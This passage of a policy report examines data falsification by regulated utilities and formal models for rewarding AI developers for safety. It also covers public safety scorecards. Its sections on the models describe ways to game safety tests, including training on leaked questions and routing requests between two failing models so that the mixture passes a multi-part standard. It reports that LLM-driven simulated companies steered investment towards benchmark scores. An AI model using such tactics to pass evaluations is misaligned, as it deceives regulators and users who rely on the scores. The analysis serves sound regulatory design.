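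Edison also had to refund $32.7 million that customers had paid towards staff bonuses calculated partly from the same data. Its refunds came to $80.7 million plus interest, and it also gave up $35 million in claims and paid a $30 million fine. CPUC (2008) put the total at $146 million. CPUC staff had asked for a fine of up to $102 million and Edison had suggested $2.5 million. The commissioners chose a moderate figure because Edison had investigated thoroughly and cooperated. A later phase of the investigation ended with the CPUC's *Decision Adopting the Performance-Based Ratemaking Phase 2 Settlement Agreement*.

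### False customer service figures at water companies

English water companies falsified service data in the same period. Southern Water exaggerated how quickly it responded to customers, and the figures fed the Overall Performance Assessment, Ofwat's composite score at the time. The problems began before 2000, and Ofwat (2007) found that they had let Southern raise its prices too much after both the 1999 and 2004 price reviews. New managers discovered the irregularities in October 2005 while installing a billing system, according to Accountancy Age's *Southern Water given £20.3m 'misreporting' fine*. The managers reported the irregularities to Ofwat and the Serious Fraud Office.

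Southern returned the excess revenue through lower bills and paid a £20.3 million fine, £19.8 million of it for misreporting. The fine was small for such a long deception because the law then let Ofwat penalise only a 12-month period, and nothing before April 2005.

Severn Trent's customer relations department hid poor service in 2005 and earlier years. Its false figures included those for kept appointments and unanswered complaints, according to the Birmingham Post. Severn Trent said its new management team had uncovered the misreporting and alerted Ofwat. Ofwat (2008) fined the company £35.8 million, including £1.1 million for the poor service itself. Ofwat also fined Thames Water £9.7 million that year for poor service and for failing to provide robust information, a lesser charge than deliberate falsification.

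Severn Trent had also supplied false leakage figures between 2000 and 2002. Ofwat (2008) recounts that an earlier inquiry, which began with an employee's allegations, uncovered these and other false data. Ofwat passed its concerns about leakage to the Serious Fraud Office, whose prosecution ended in a separate £2 million fine.

### Missing samples at Southern Water

Since 2009, sewerage companies in England have sampled their own treated wastewater and sent the results to the Environment Agency. When too little water is flowing to take a sample, one of the two sampling programmes requires the company to come back on another day. Under the other, the Agency's guidance treats the missing sample as a pass.

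Southern's staff exploited the second rule between 2010 and 2017 (Ofwat, 2019). They knew the sampling dates, which the company should have kept from them. Before a sample was due at a works that might fail, they sent wastewater away by tanker or pumped it back round the works, so that none reached the sampling point. Some employees felt that senior managers had pressed them to do it. Southern later reviewed 584 occasions with no flow and judged that staff had very probably faked 99 of them and probably faked another 71.

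A few treatment works made a large difference to Southern's penalties. One target was the share of the population served by works that met their permits. The penalty started below 99.9% and reached its maximum of £16.8 million a year at 99.8%. Southern had reported 100% for 2015–16, but the corrected figure was 97.41%. Another measure was the number of works that failed, and the correction raised the 2013–14 figure from 5 to at least 11 out of 298. This led to £58 million of penalties spread over three years. The figures for the first two years had not changed, so Ofwat presumably judged the three years together. In all, Southern had avoided £75 million of penalties.

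The Environment Agency told Ofwat in December 2016 that it was investigating Southern's data, and Ofwat demanded documents in June 2017. While collecting them, Southern found emails about the sampling. In November 2017 it started an internal investigation that covered about 3 million emails and attachments, and in March 2018 it told Ofwat what it had found.

Ofwat decided on a penalty of £37.7 million, or 6.7% of Southern's wholesale wastewater revenue, then cut it to £3 million. Southern agreed to give customers £31.7 million of the difference in rebates instead of paying it to the Treasury as a fine, and Ofwat took off the other £3 million in return for early repayment of other money. Southern also repaid £91.2 million for the penalties it had avoided and the delay in paying them, which brought the rebates to about £123 million over five years.

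The company also promised not to pay staff bonuses for personal goals on wastewater compliance in years when it missed its own wastewater targets. This ties staff pay more closely to the figure that staff had falsified, so it helps only if they can no longer influence the samples. The 2008 fine evidently did not prevent a second deception, which was under way by 2010.

### Weak data without fraud

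Some wrong figures come from poor records. An outside consultant said Southern's data on sewage spills in 2016 and 2017 could have been wrong by as much as 25%, and an analysis of several sewage works found both under-reporting and over-reporting. Errors in both directions suggest carelessness, since a company that falsifies its records has little reason to make itself look worse. Errors that all make the firm look better are less conclusive, because they can occur without deception, as they did when longer claim forms at US hospitals made readmission rates look better.

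Inaccurate data can be expensive for a company even without deliberate falsification. Thames Water misreported sewer flooding in 2010, and Ofwat's *Misreporting sewer flooding data* records no evidence that it did so deliberately. Thames still accepted a £79 million cut in its regulated capital value, the investment on which Ofwat lets it earn a return, and paid £7 million towards hardship and community projects. According to Ofwat, the formal fine was £1. The package cost more than twice Severn Trent's fine for deliberate falsification, though most of it goes to customers as lower bills.

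Ofwat has since used a simpler response, holding back the bonus. Affinity Water reported that it had cut leakage by 15.8% by 2022–23 against a target of 14%, which would have earned it £439,000. It also disclosed that six main parts of its calculation did not follow the required method. Ofwat's *Draft determination of Affinity Water's in-period outcome delivery incentives for 2022-23* (2023) set the payment to zero and deferred the decision. It also removed £133,000 that Affinity had claimed after revising its figures for the two previous years.

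A regulator can withhold payment without proving intent. Ofwat took more than two years to prove intent in Southern's case, from its demand for documents to its final decision. Deferring a bonus also gives the company a reason to correct its method quickly. But Affinity lost its payment because it had admitted the problem, while a company that kept quiet could have collected the bonus until someone checked.

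### How the cases compare

| Case | Who collected the data | What the data affected | What exposed the problem | Cost to the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edison's surveys | An agency, using Edison's phone list | $2 million per point | Anonymous letters | $48 million of rewards refunded or refused |
| Edison's injuries | Edison | $35 million of rewards over seven years | Edison's inquiry after the letters | All $35 million refunded or refused |
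| Southern's and Severn Trent's service figures | The companies | Price limits | New managers | Fines of £20.3 million and £35.8 million, plus money returned through bills |
| Southern's wastewater samples | Southern | Up to £16.8 million a year on each of two measures | Regulators' inquiries and the company's emails | £91.2 million repaid, plus £34.7 million |
| Affinity's leakage | Affinity | £439,000 | Affinity's own disclosure | Bonus withheld |

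The costs for Edison leave out its $30 million fine and the refunded staff bonuses.

The companies collected almost all of this data themselves, and the one outside agency depended on a company for its list of customers. C-MeX has a similar weakness, because only a water company's own records show who has recently contacted it. In the two best-documented cases, staff mostly removed bad results before anyone could record them. A regulator can reduce the reward for this by refusing to count a missing result as a pass, and by checking whether the missing customers or samples resemble the rest.

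The regulator paid the companies, but the people who altered the data were thinking about their own jobs. Edison said most of the planners had never heard of the CPUC's scheme. They knew that their managers judged them on survey scores and that their annual bonuses depended partly on the same results. By 1999 the maximum bonus for a unionised employee had risen from $400 to about $3,600 a year. Even a modest reward for the firm may therefore create strong pressure to cheat if managers pass the incentive on to individual employees.

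These frauds came to light because insiders wrote letters, new managers had no reason to protect their predecessors' results, or a regulator demanded internal documents, not because a routine check of the figures looked wrong. Edison's auditors examined its injury records in 1998, 1999 and 2001 without knowing that first-aid cases counted towards the rewards. No rival exposed any of these frauds, but Edison and Southern had absolute targets for the surveys, injuries and samples, so no rival lost money when they cheated. These cases therefore can't show whether firms in a relative scheme would report one another.

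The penalties were low compared with the gains, given how likely a firm is to escape detection. Southern's sampling fraud was worth £91.2 million to the company and cost it £125.9 million once exposed. A company that cared only about money would have stayed honest only if it thought its chance of being caught was above 72% (91.2 divided by 125.9). The largest fine the law allowed, £55.9 million, would have lowered that threshold only to 62%.

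For Edison, the equivalent figure is 79% if all the money it collected or claimed depended on false data, and about 40% if it would have earned half of that money honestly. These estimates leave out legal costs, damaged careers and, in Southern's case, the Environment Agency's criminal investigations. All of these add to deterrence.

The Environment, Food and Rural Affairs Committee's *Reforming the water sector* (2026), published in November, has since called for "sufficient verification of data supplied by companies" and secure funding for monitoring. The committee wants regulators to intervene faster in failing companies rather than impose ever larger fines, with a real threat of special administration, in which administrators take over the company. The emphasis on verification makes sense because the law limits fines, which makes the chance of detection easier to raise. Verification would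 have to include the original records, though, because an auditor who checked only Southern's arithmetic would have found that the passes were counted correctly.

Detected cases are poor evidence of how common falsification is. They come disproportionately from companies where an employee complained or the management changed, and a fraud that suits everyone involved produces no enforcement decision. If investigators exposed 15% of continuing frauds each year, about a third would still be hidden after seven years, the length of Edison's survey fraud. The true exposure rate could be much higher or lower, and a burst of cases may only mean that regulators have started looking. In its 2015–16 annual report, published before Ofwat opened its investigation, Southern placed itself alongside the industry's leaders in wastewater treatment.

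## Formal models of rewarding AI developers for safety

Regulators have paid water companies, hospitals and insurers based on their scores for years. The evidence on paying AI developers this way comes almost entirely from mathematical models and simulations, in which hypothetical companies choose whatever earns them the most.

Of the models described here, only the one in Bornstein, Che and colleagues (2024), *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence*, pays AI developers relative to their peers. The next four models reward or penalise a company for its own conduct, regardless of how its rivals perform. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, let companies in a technology race reward safe rivals or punish unsafe ones. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, modelled a government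 that pays private auditors to deter unsafe companies. Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, studied licences for any company that meets a standard, and Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, compared minimum standards, fines and subsidies. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, simulated a market with no safety payments, where a company still gains from outscoring its rivals because customers and investors look at the scores.

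| Model | What decides a company's reward or penalty | Compared with peers? | How a company can game the measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bornstein and colleagues | Passing a threshold, then beating a random rival | Yes | It can't |
| Han and colleagues | Rivals, who see whether it works safely | No | It can't |
| Bova and colleagues | An auditor, who may catch it working unsafely | No | By working safely only when the auditor is good |
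| Singh and colleagues | A test against a standard | No | By mixing models that would each fail |
| Dave and colleagues | Customers and investors | Only through the market | By investing in what raises scores instead of what customers need |
| Tsoy | Accident costs, fees and regulation | No | It can't |

### An auction for safety

Bornstein and colleagues call their scheme CIRCA, short for Compliance-Incentivized Regulatory-Centered Auction. It works in four steps:

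1. The regulator sets a compliance threshold, a minimum safety score for every model, and announces a premium, such as a tax credit or faster approval.
2. Each company decides whether to enter and how much to spend on making its model safer. It can't recover this money if it loses.
3. The regulator tests the models and bars any that score below the threshold.
4. It pairs the remaining models at random. Both models in a pair can go on sale, but only the company with the safer one receives the premium.

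The threshold is a gate and the premium is a relative reward. The size of the gap between two models doesn't matter, so the last step is a small tournament. Let *k* be the cost of reaching the threshold, *b* what the company spends, *d* the value of selling its model and *v* the value it puts on the premium. Its payoff is

- −*b* if it spends less than *k*
- *d* − *b* if it spends at least *k* but its rival spends more
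- *d* + *v* − *b* if it spends at least *k* and more than its rival.

A company knows its own *d* and *v* but only the general spread of its rivals' values. Companies that value the premium more spend more on winning it, so a company beats any rival that values the premium less. Each company raises its spending until another dollar costs as much as the extra chance of winning is worth. In equilibrium, where no company gains by changing its plan alone, each one spends

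*b* = *k* + (chance that the rival values the premium less) × (average value of the premium to such rivals)

The second part is always positive, so every company that enters goes beyond the threshold.

Suppose the total value companies place on a sale and a premium is uniformly distributed between zero and $1 billion, the premium makes up between zero and half of that total, and reaching the threshold costs $500 million. Company X values the sale at $600 million and the premium at $200 million. About 55% of its possible rivals value the premium less, at $100 million on average, so X spends $55 million more than the threshold requires. Its expected profit is $155 million, compared with $100 million if the regulator offered no premium. Company Y values the sale at $450 million, so it would stay out without a premium. If it values the premium at $300 million, it enters and spends $619 million.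 It has an 81% chance of winning the premium and an expected profit of about $75 million, but if it doesn't win, it loses $169 million.

### Where the gains of 20% and 15% come from

Bornstein and colleagues report that CIRCA raises compliance by about 20% and participation by about 15%, compared with the same threshold and no premium. Under that baseline, a company either spends exactly *k* or stays out. Both gains are calculated from the model's formulas, not observed in real companies.

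The 20% measures spending, and how much safety that buys depends on how steeply the cost of safety rises. It is also close to the top of the range for most thresholds. With the evenly spread values of the example, the formula gives these averages for the companies that enter:

| Cost of reaching the threshold | Average spending above that cost |
|---|---|
| $250 million | 19% |
| $500 million | 12% |
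| $750 million | 10% |

When meeting the threshold costs $500 million, the share of companies that enter rises from about 31% to about 39%. The gain shrinks towards zero if the threshold is very cheap to meet, because everyone enters anyway, or very expensive, because hardly anyone does.

A rule with no premium is also a weak baseline, since almost any payment for extra safety would beat it. A fairer test would compare the auction with spending the same money on an absolute target. If the regulator offered X its premium for reaching a safety level that costs $600 million, X would spend $600 million, $45 million more than it spends in the auction. But the regulator would have to know roughly what that level costs, and it would have to pay every company that reached it. CIRCA needs neither that knowledge nor an open-ended budget, which is the usual argument for rewarding relative performance.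 Bornstein and colleagues did not compare the two schemes, so the calculations can't show which buys more safety per dollar.

The equilibrium also held in 100,000 simulated contests, where a company that spent up to 50% more or less than the formula recommends always did worse. This tests the algebra, not whether real companies would behave this way. The algebra is also approximate, because it counts every company whose total value exceeds the cost of the threshold as a possible rival, though some of these would expect a loss and stay out. For example, a company that values the sale at $330 million and the premium at $220 million would expect to lose about $100 million. The conclusion that a premium draws extra spending still holds, but the exact amounts are less certain.

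### CIRCA's assumptions about spending, testing and cheating

The model assumes that a higher score always costs more and that the same spending buys the same score at every company. Bornstein and colleagues tested the first assumption on image classifiers that guess a person's gender. As they raised the share of training images from the minority racial group from 5% to 50%, the average gap in error rates between groups fell at every step, from 22.55 to 9.38. This test covers only one kind of harm in one kind of small model. They also cite findings that larger models and longer computing time per answer improve resistance to attacks. If so, a company could win a safety premium partly by building a bigger model, which it may have wanted to do anyway.

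The incentive weakens if companies differ in skill, as in any unequal tournament. In the model the higher spender always wins, but in a real contest a company might also lose through sampling error in the test. Random pairing is another source of luck. With four companies, the second-safest has a one in three chance of being paired with the safest and losing. Bornstein and colleagues suggest either repeating the draw many times and sharing out the premium by number of wins, or paying by rank, so that the median company gets half the premium. Either method would remove most of the luck from pairing.

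Their second assumption is that the company and the regulator test on data from the same distribution, so the company knows what score to expect. They defend it by pointing to widely used public datasets. But a company can train on a public test, so the data that best satisfy this assumption are also the easiest to game. A private test would be harder to game but would leave companies less sure of their scores.

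The third assumption, that nobody games the test, matters most. If X could gain the same points for $10 million by training on leaked questions, it would save $45 million and still win as often. Its rivals would then have to do the same or lose. The incentive to cheat is much larger at the gate, where a company that could fake the whole threshold score would save up to $500 million. A regulator that detected 20% of such frauds would need a penalty of $2.5 billion to deter them. Bornstein and colleagues leave the testing protocol to future work, but suggest that companies give the regulator access to the model or its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), backed by audits and the threat of legal action.

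Bornstein and colleagues don't model collusion, although a few AI developers would compete in these contests repeatedly. If all companies agreed to stop at the threshold and the regulator broke ties by tossing a coin, X would expect a profit of $200 million instead of $155 million, and Y would gain too. They extend the scheme to repeated auctions, but companies still treat each auction separately. They note that companies could then submit half-trained models early, since a failed attempt at the premium costs nothing extra, and that the regulator could limit the number of entries.

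### Rewards and punishments in a race

CIRCA's premium could be faster approval, which would help one AI developer reach the market before another. Han and colleagues studied incentives that work through speed, using a model in which pairs of companies race for a large prize over about 100 rounds. A safe company pays a small cost each round and moves at speed 1. An unsafe company skips the cost and moves faster, but may suffer a disaster that wipes out its gains. The table shows the average payoff per round when unsafe companies move at speed 1.5 and face a 50% risk of disaster.

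| Choices | Safe company | Unsafe company |
|---|---|---|
| Both safe | 51 | |
| Both unsafe | | 38.5 |
| One of each | 0.6 | 76.2 |

Both companies do better if both are safe, but each gains by being unsafe, whatever the other does. At this speed, this conflict arises when the risk is between 33% and 78%. Above 78%, companies learn to choose safety without any incentive. Below 33%, the companies together earn more by taking the risk.

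Han and colleagues then let safe companies give up some of their own speed to slow an unsafe rival, for example by reporting misconduct or refusing to collaborate, or to help a safe one, for example by sharing staff and knowledge. Punishment reduced unsafe behaviour in the middle range, even when the punisher lost as much speed as its rival. But when punishment slowed the rival a lot and the punisher only a little, it also stopped companies from taking risks below 33%, which the researchers call over-regulation. Rewards didn't cause this harm, but they worked better than punishment only when the rewarding company gave up a lot of speed and its rival gained much more, as when a company gave up 1.5 units to add 3 to its rival's speed. Han and colleagues conclude that rewards are safer when the level of risk is unknown, but that punishment is stronger when the risk is clearly high.

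That advice depends on the model's assumption that a disaster harms only the company that caused it. The range in which risk-taking is "preferred" therefore doesn't account for harm to anyone else. If the public also suffers, punishment is justified at a lower level of risk. The model also assumes that each company can see whether its rival worked safely in the previous round, which a real company could hardly do.

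In the model, a company that helps safe rivals always earns less than a safe company that doesn't, so helpers stay rare. Relative rewards would make helping even less profitable, because they pay a premium for beating those rivals.

### Paying the auditors

If companies can't see each other's safety work, someone else has to check it. Bova and colleagues modelled a government that requires every AI company to hire a private auditor. A good auditor catches an unsafe company 60% of the time but earns 1 unit less than a poor auditor, which never catches anyone. The government can't tell good auditors from poor ones. Each company knows whether its auditor is good or poor before it decides how safely to work.

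A bounty pays an auditor 1.2 units for each unsafe company it catches. Under the alternative, which Bova and colleagues call a vigilant incentive, every auditor receives 1.2 units but loses them if the government finds that it missed unsafe behaviour. The table shows what each auditor earns.

| Companies' behaviour | Bounty, good auditor | Bounty, poor auditor | Vigilant, good auditor | Vigilant, poor auditor |
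|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe only under a good auditor | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |

The bounty fails because it pays auditors for finding violations, which good auditors prevent. Companies behave while a good auditor is watching, so the auditor earns no bounties and can't cover its costs. Auditors then stop investing, and companies go back to unsafe work. Bova and colleagues add that a bounty gives auditors a reason to invent or exaggerate violations. The vigilant incentive rewards deterrence, so good auditors can survive. It isn't stable either, because a poor auditor earns more than a good one once companies are always safe. In the simulation, auditors sometimes grow complacent and unsafe work returns for a while.

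The vigilant incentive also assumes that the government can find what an auditor missed. A government that could do this reliably would need auditors less, as Bova and colleagues partly concede when they say that governments must themselves keep monitoring AI companies. Checking a sample of each auditor's work may be enough, but the model gives no sample size.

*Both eyes open* (Bova 2024), the journal version, reports that the payments had less effect when the market had about 10 AI companies instead of 50, which is a problem if a scheme covers only the few that build the most advanced models. Like Han and colleagues' race, the basic model leaves out harm to the public. An illustration for large language models assumes a risk of about 50% and unsafe development that is four times as fast. Under these assumptions, the model treats most unsafe development as worthwhile, because the risk would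 have to exceed 75% before the companies were better off developing safely. When Bova and colleagues added a public harm worth 20% of the benefit of getting the technology early, auditing did much more good.

### Standards that companies can pass with bad models

Singh and colleagues asked when a regulator can design a test that keeps out every company below a standard and lets in every company above it. A company pays a fee to enter and receives a licence whose value depends on its test results. In one experiment the fee was 15 and the licence was worth at most 250. A company below the standard can expect to profit only if its chance of winning the full licence is above 6%, because 6% of 250 is 15. If the test is accurate enough to keep that chance below 6%, these companies stay out and the regulator does not have to prove anything against them. A more valuable licence requires a higher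 fee or a more accurate test.

They proved that such a scheme exists only if any random mixture of failing models also fails. Formally, the set of failing results must be closed and convex. Many sensible-looking rules break this condition. Suppose a model must score at least 50 both on refusing dangerous requests and on giving sound medical advice. Model G scores 90 and 40, and model H scores 40 and 90, so both fail. A company that sends each question to G or H with equal probability scores 65 on both tests and passes.

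Whether this is gaming depends on what the regulator wants. On average, the mixture treats an ordinary customer the same way as a single model that scores 65 on both tests. But someone with a dangerous request can keep resending it until it reaches H, so the mixture is worse if the regulator is worried about the most determined users.

The regulator can close the loophole by banning every mixture of failing models. In this example, a company would then need about 150 points across the two tests, so one that scored 70 on both would fail despite being well above the original standard. Alternatively, the regulator could set one threshold for a weighted average, which satisfies the condition. But with equal weights, a model that scored 100 on refusals and 10 on medical advice would average 55 and pass a threshold of 50. The theorem therefore conflicts with the usual advice to add gates so that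 firms can't offset a bad result with a good one. A regulator that uses several gates for AI models has to accept some mixtures of failing models or reject some good companies.

Mixing models is the main form of gaming in this work. The test cases come from a fixed population, and a company can't study them in advance or behave differently during the test.

### Secret tests in a simulated market

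In Dave and colleagues' simulation, companies gamed their scores without being told to. The simulation included six AI companies, an organisation that ran benchmarks (standard tests of AI models), a regulator, investors and 51 groups of customers. In some runs, language models made the strategic decisions for the companies, the regulator and the investors, and in others fixed rules did. Over 40 monthly rounds, each company divided its budget between research, safety and product work. Companies learned from their scores which abilities the benchmarks rewarded, and put more research into those. Because the benchmarks gave too much weight to reasoning and coding, and too little to safety late in a run, a company could climb the rankings while moving away from what its customers needed.

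The researchers then compared public benchmarks with private versions that had somewhat different weights. For each benchmark, they measured the gap between a company's score and the satisfaction of the customers who most needed the ability it tested. When language models made the decisions, the private versions narrowed the gap on 10 of 13 benchmarks and widened it on the other 3, which covered clinical reasoning, legal reasoning and following instructions.

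A secret test can make a score less accurate. Suppose the companies' models score 80 on reasoning but 50 on medical knowledge. A public medical test that weights knowledge at 65% and reasoning at 35% would give them 60.5. If the secret version weights knowledge at only 50%, they score 65, though their customers are no better served. Secret weights are therefore useful only if they still reflect what customers need.

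The result is weaker evidence about deterring gaming than it seems. In the runs with fixed rules, the researchers rescored the same models with both sets of weights, and the change in weights accounted for 93–96% of the change in the gap. Companies hardly changed their investments in response to secrecy. The simulation also doesn't separately model training on leaked questions, which is the most obvious reason to keep a test private. The researchers chose the hidden weights and the customers' needs. When they counted only the customers who care most about safety, the gap switched between narrowing and widening on 4 of the 13 benchmarks.

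### Which companies to pay

Tsoy models a supply chain in which one company sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. The agencies pay for accidents, like wrong legal advice about a cancelled booking, so they will pay more for a safer model. Tsoy found that competition generally pushes these firms to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit, while the language model's maker may spend too little because it captures only part of the benefit.

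Suppose ten agencies would each gain $1 million from safety work that costs the maker $6 million. The total gain exceeds the cost, but if the maker can recover only half the gain through higher fees, it would earn $5 million and lose money on the work. A subsidy of just over $1 million would make the work profitable. In the model, minimum standards and fines for accidents also increase safety work, but they reduce profits, and a very strict standard could drive the maker out of the market. Subsidies avoid these problems but use public money. The main model doesn't include relative rewards because it has only one maker, with no peers for comparison.

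Tsoy's model assumes perfect enforcement and leaves out catastrophic risks, so it can't show how companies would game a standard or what would prevent the worst outcomes. Its measure of welfare also omits harm to consumers from accidents, though an appendix discusses a version that includes it.

In the model in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025), a weak standard that applies only to the firms adapting an AI model can make the final product less safe. The AI model's maker knows that those firms must meet the standard anyway, so it does less safety work itself. In one numerical example with three such firms, such a standard lowered safety for two of them, and adding a standard for the maker removed the problem. Tsoy found no backfiring, and attributes the difference to the earlier model's simple cost formula and lack of competition between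 the firms. Both results follow from their assumptions, but data on how much safety work makers stop doing when their customers face a standard could settle which model describes the AI industry.

### What models can show without field data

A model can show that an argument for a design fails, which helps a regulator avoid bad designs before it has any data. Bova and colleagues show that a bounty can undermine itself in one plausible case, where companies notice how good their auditor is. Singh and colleagues' theorem is stronger because it rules out a perfect test for a whole class of checklists, whatever the companies' costs.

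The models give much weaker evidence about the size of an effect. CIRCA's 20% depends on an invented spread of values, and nobody has measured how AI developers' safety scores change with their spending. People may also depart from the equilibrium, as students did when they colluded in the laboratory test of yardstick competition. A similar experiment on CIRCA would be cheap. Small groups could play repeated auctions, some groups with the premium and others with an absolute target that costs the same. Some players could have a hidden way to buy points without improving safety.

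Simulations in which language models play companies don't replace such experiments. Dave and colleagues describe their simulation as a source of hypotheses and write that it "predicts no real market". Its fixed-rule and language-model versions agreed on the direction of change for 12 of 13 benchmarks, but both used the same scoring formulas, so their agreement can't confirm that those formulas describe real benchmarks.

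## Safety scorecards for AI companies and what a reward could be tied to

The formal models assume that a regulator can score each AI company's safety. Two non-profits publish composite scores of roughly this kind, based mostly on what the companies say about themselves.

### How the two scores work

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, such as current harms, safety frameworks and information sharing. The institute's staff gathered public evidence up to 3 June and sent every company a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the domains they knew about. The institute converted the letters to numbers, from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+, and averaged them across experts in each domain, then across the six domains.

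The domains count equally, but within a domain each expert decides how much each indicator matters, and the institute keeps the individual grades confidential. A company therefore can't tell which indicator lowered its score most. As with random weights, this discourages a company from working only on the indicators that are easiest to improve, but it would also make a payment hard to check, which was one of Humana's complaints about its star ratings. Two indicators reward cooperation with the institute, one for answering its survey and the other for endorsing a 2025 call it organised to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

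Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored only the safety frameworks that twelve AI companies had published. These policies set out how a company will find and limit catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons. The researchers, from the non-profit SaferAI, marked each framework on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. One criterion is whether the company states the most risk it is willing to accept. A framework gets 0% on a criterion it ignores and 100% if it meets the highest standard, with five steps in between. The criteria have different weights and fall into four groups that count equally: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. A firm promise scores higher than a statement that the company "may consider" something.

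| Company | AI Safety Index, July 2026 (0 to 4.3) | Safety framework score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 34% |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 20% |
| Meta | 1.32 | 21% |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | – |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | – |
| xAI | 0.65 | 16% |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | – |
| Mistral | 0.33 | – |
| G42 | – | 24% |
| Microsoft | – | 18% |
| Amazon | – | 18% |
| NVIDIA | – | 16% |
| Magic | – | 11% |
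| Naver | – | 10% |
| Cohere | – | 8% |
| Median | 0.88 | 18% |

The highest grade on the Index is a C+ and the median is a D−. In the framework study, G42 came third with a framework that SaferAI had helped to write. The researchers disclosed this, but a regulator that paid companies based on the results could hardly allow such a conflict of interest.

Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it copied the best provision that any of the twelve had adopted on each criterion. The gap is widest for governance, where such a company would score 75% against a median of 20%, and narrowest for analysing risk, where it would score 39% against 17%.

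The 54% probably overstates what peers have achieved, because the highest of twelve marks is often one that the scorers set too high. If all twelve frameworks deserved 25% on a criterion and the scorers wrongly gave 50% one time in ten, there would be a 72% chance that at least one company got 50%. Two more researchers reviewed all the marks, which should make such errors rarer. The figure is still useful to a regulator, because a company can't easily call a provision impractical when a competitor has already adopted it.

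Both scores depend heavily on what companies write down. Stelling and colleagues took the frameworks at face value, but note that xAI released Grok 4 without the report on test results that its framework had promised. The Future of Life Institute can't verify companies' statements either. A company could raise its framework score by changing "may" to "will" throughout the document. California law makes firm promises riskier than vague ones, because a company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. But a $50 million reward for firmer wording would outweigh dozens of such fines.

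### Meta and Google DeepMind

Only five companies have both scores. Among these five, Anthropic ranks first, OpenAI second and xAI last on both. Stelling and colleagues scored Meta one point above Google DeepMind, but the Index has Google DeepMind well ahead. AI Lab Watch, another scorecard, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to what each scorecard counts. Meta's framework describes in more detail how a threat could unfold and how the company will monitor models after release, whereas Google DeepMind's relies more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". The other two scorecards also count safety research and the reports companies publish on individual models. A regulator's decision to reward what companies promise or what they do would therefore also determine which of the two companies is paid more.

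The one-point gap in the framework scores is also too small to be reliable. With 65 criteria, raising the score on one criterion of average weight from 25% to 50% adds about 0.4 points, so three such changes could reverse the order. The Index uses SaferAI's indicators in its safety frameworks domain, where its experts gave Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C−, though both companies had revised their frameworks by then.

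### The payment rule applied to the Index

The next table is only an illustration, since the institute did not design the Index to decide payments. The table applies the rule from the five-firm example to the nine scores, with a maximum bonus of 6% of revenue and a maximum penalty of 12%. The last column leaves out the three Chinese companies because an American or European regulator might have little power over them.

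| Company | Score | Payment, all nine companies (%) | Payment without the Chinese companies (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | +6 | +6 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | +4.7 | +3.7 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | +3.8 | +2.1 |
| Meta | 1.32 | +1.5 | −3.1 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | 0 | – |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | −0.2 | – |
| xAI | 0.65 | −5.0 | −9.1 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | −8.9 | – |
| Mistral | 0.33 | −12 | −12 |

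Whether Meta earns a bonus or pays a penalty depends on which companies are in the group, because leaving out the Chinese companies raises the median from 0.88 to 1.67. With all nine companies included, a tenth of a point is worth 0.3% of revenue to a company above the median and 2.2% to one below it. If one of five experts grading a domain raised DeepSeek from an F to a D−, DeepSeek would save 0.5% of its revenue.

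Anthropic would receive the full bonus for a C+, even though no company scored above a D+ for existential safety, which covers preparation for AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. The bonus would not reflect the experts' finding that the whole group's efforts were inadequate.

A percentage of revenue is also a poor base for rewarding AI companies. Meta earns most of its money from advertising, and Google builds its models into its search engine, so a regulator could not easily say how much of either company's revenue comes from AI. Ofwat pays and penalises water companies through its price controls, but AI companies set their own prices, so the money for a reward would have to come from somewhere else.

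### Tax credits, contracts and medals

*Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) proposes several rewards that a government could offer without controlling prices. One is a tax credit for safety research, modelled on a US credit for developing drugs for rare diseases. Arbel, a law professor, argues that AI companies have money for safety but choose to spend it on other things. OpenAI, for example, publicly promised its safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured, but gave it 1% to 2%. A credit would make the next safety project cheaper than the next project of another kind.

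Safety research is hard to tell from ordinary development, since models often do better on safety tests just by being more capable. Arbel argues that companies already invest as much as they want in capabilities, so an elaborate scheme to divert a modest subsidy would be irrational. But a company wouldn't need an elaborate scheme if it already spent $400 million on work that could count as safety research, because a 20% credit would give it $80 million for doing nothing new. A credit only for spending above last year's level would avoid most of this waste, but a company could then delay projects one year to claim a larger credit the next.

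A tax credit could also go to customers. Arbel suggests perhaps 10% for people and businesses that use AI services with a safety certificate. The credit could influence foreign companies, as American energy-efficiency credits influenced the design of Korean appliances. At 10%, a company that sells $10 billion of eligible services a year and keeps half the value of the credit through higher prices would gain $500 million a year from the certificate, even if it obtained the certificate with false data.

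A government can also favour safer companies when it buys AI services. Under Arbel's proposed charter, companies that lead on safety would get priority in federal contracts, faster security clearances and access to government data. But the officials who buy AI may want fewer safeguards. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic forfeited a Pentagon contract after it refused to allow unrestricted use of its model because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. A procurement preference would work only if the department awarding the contract had to follow someone else's safety score.

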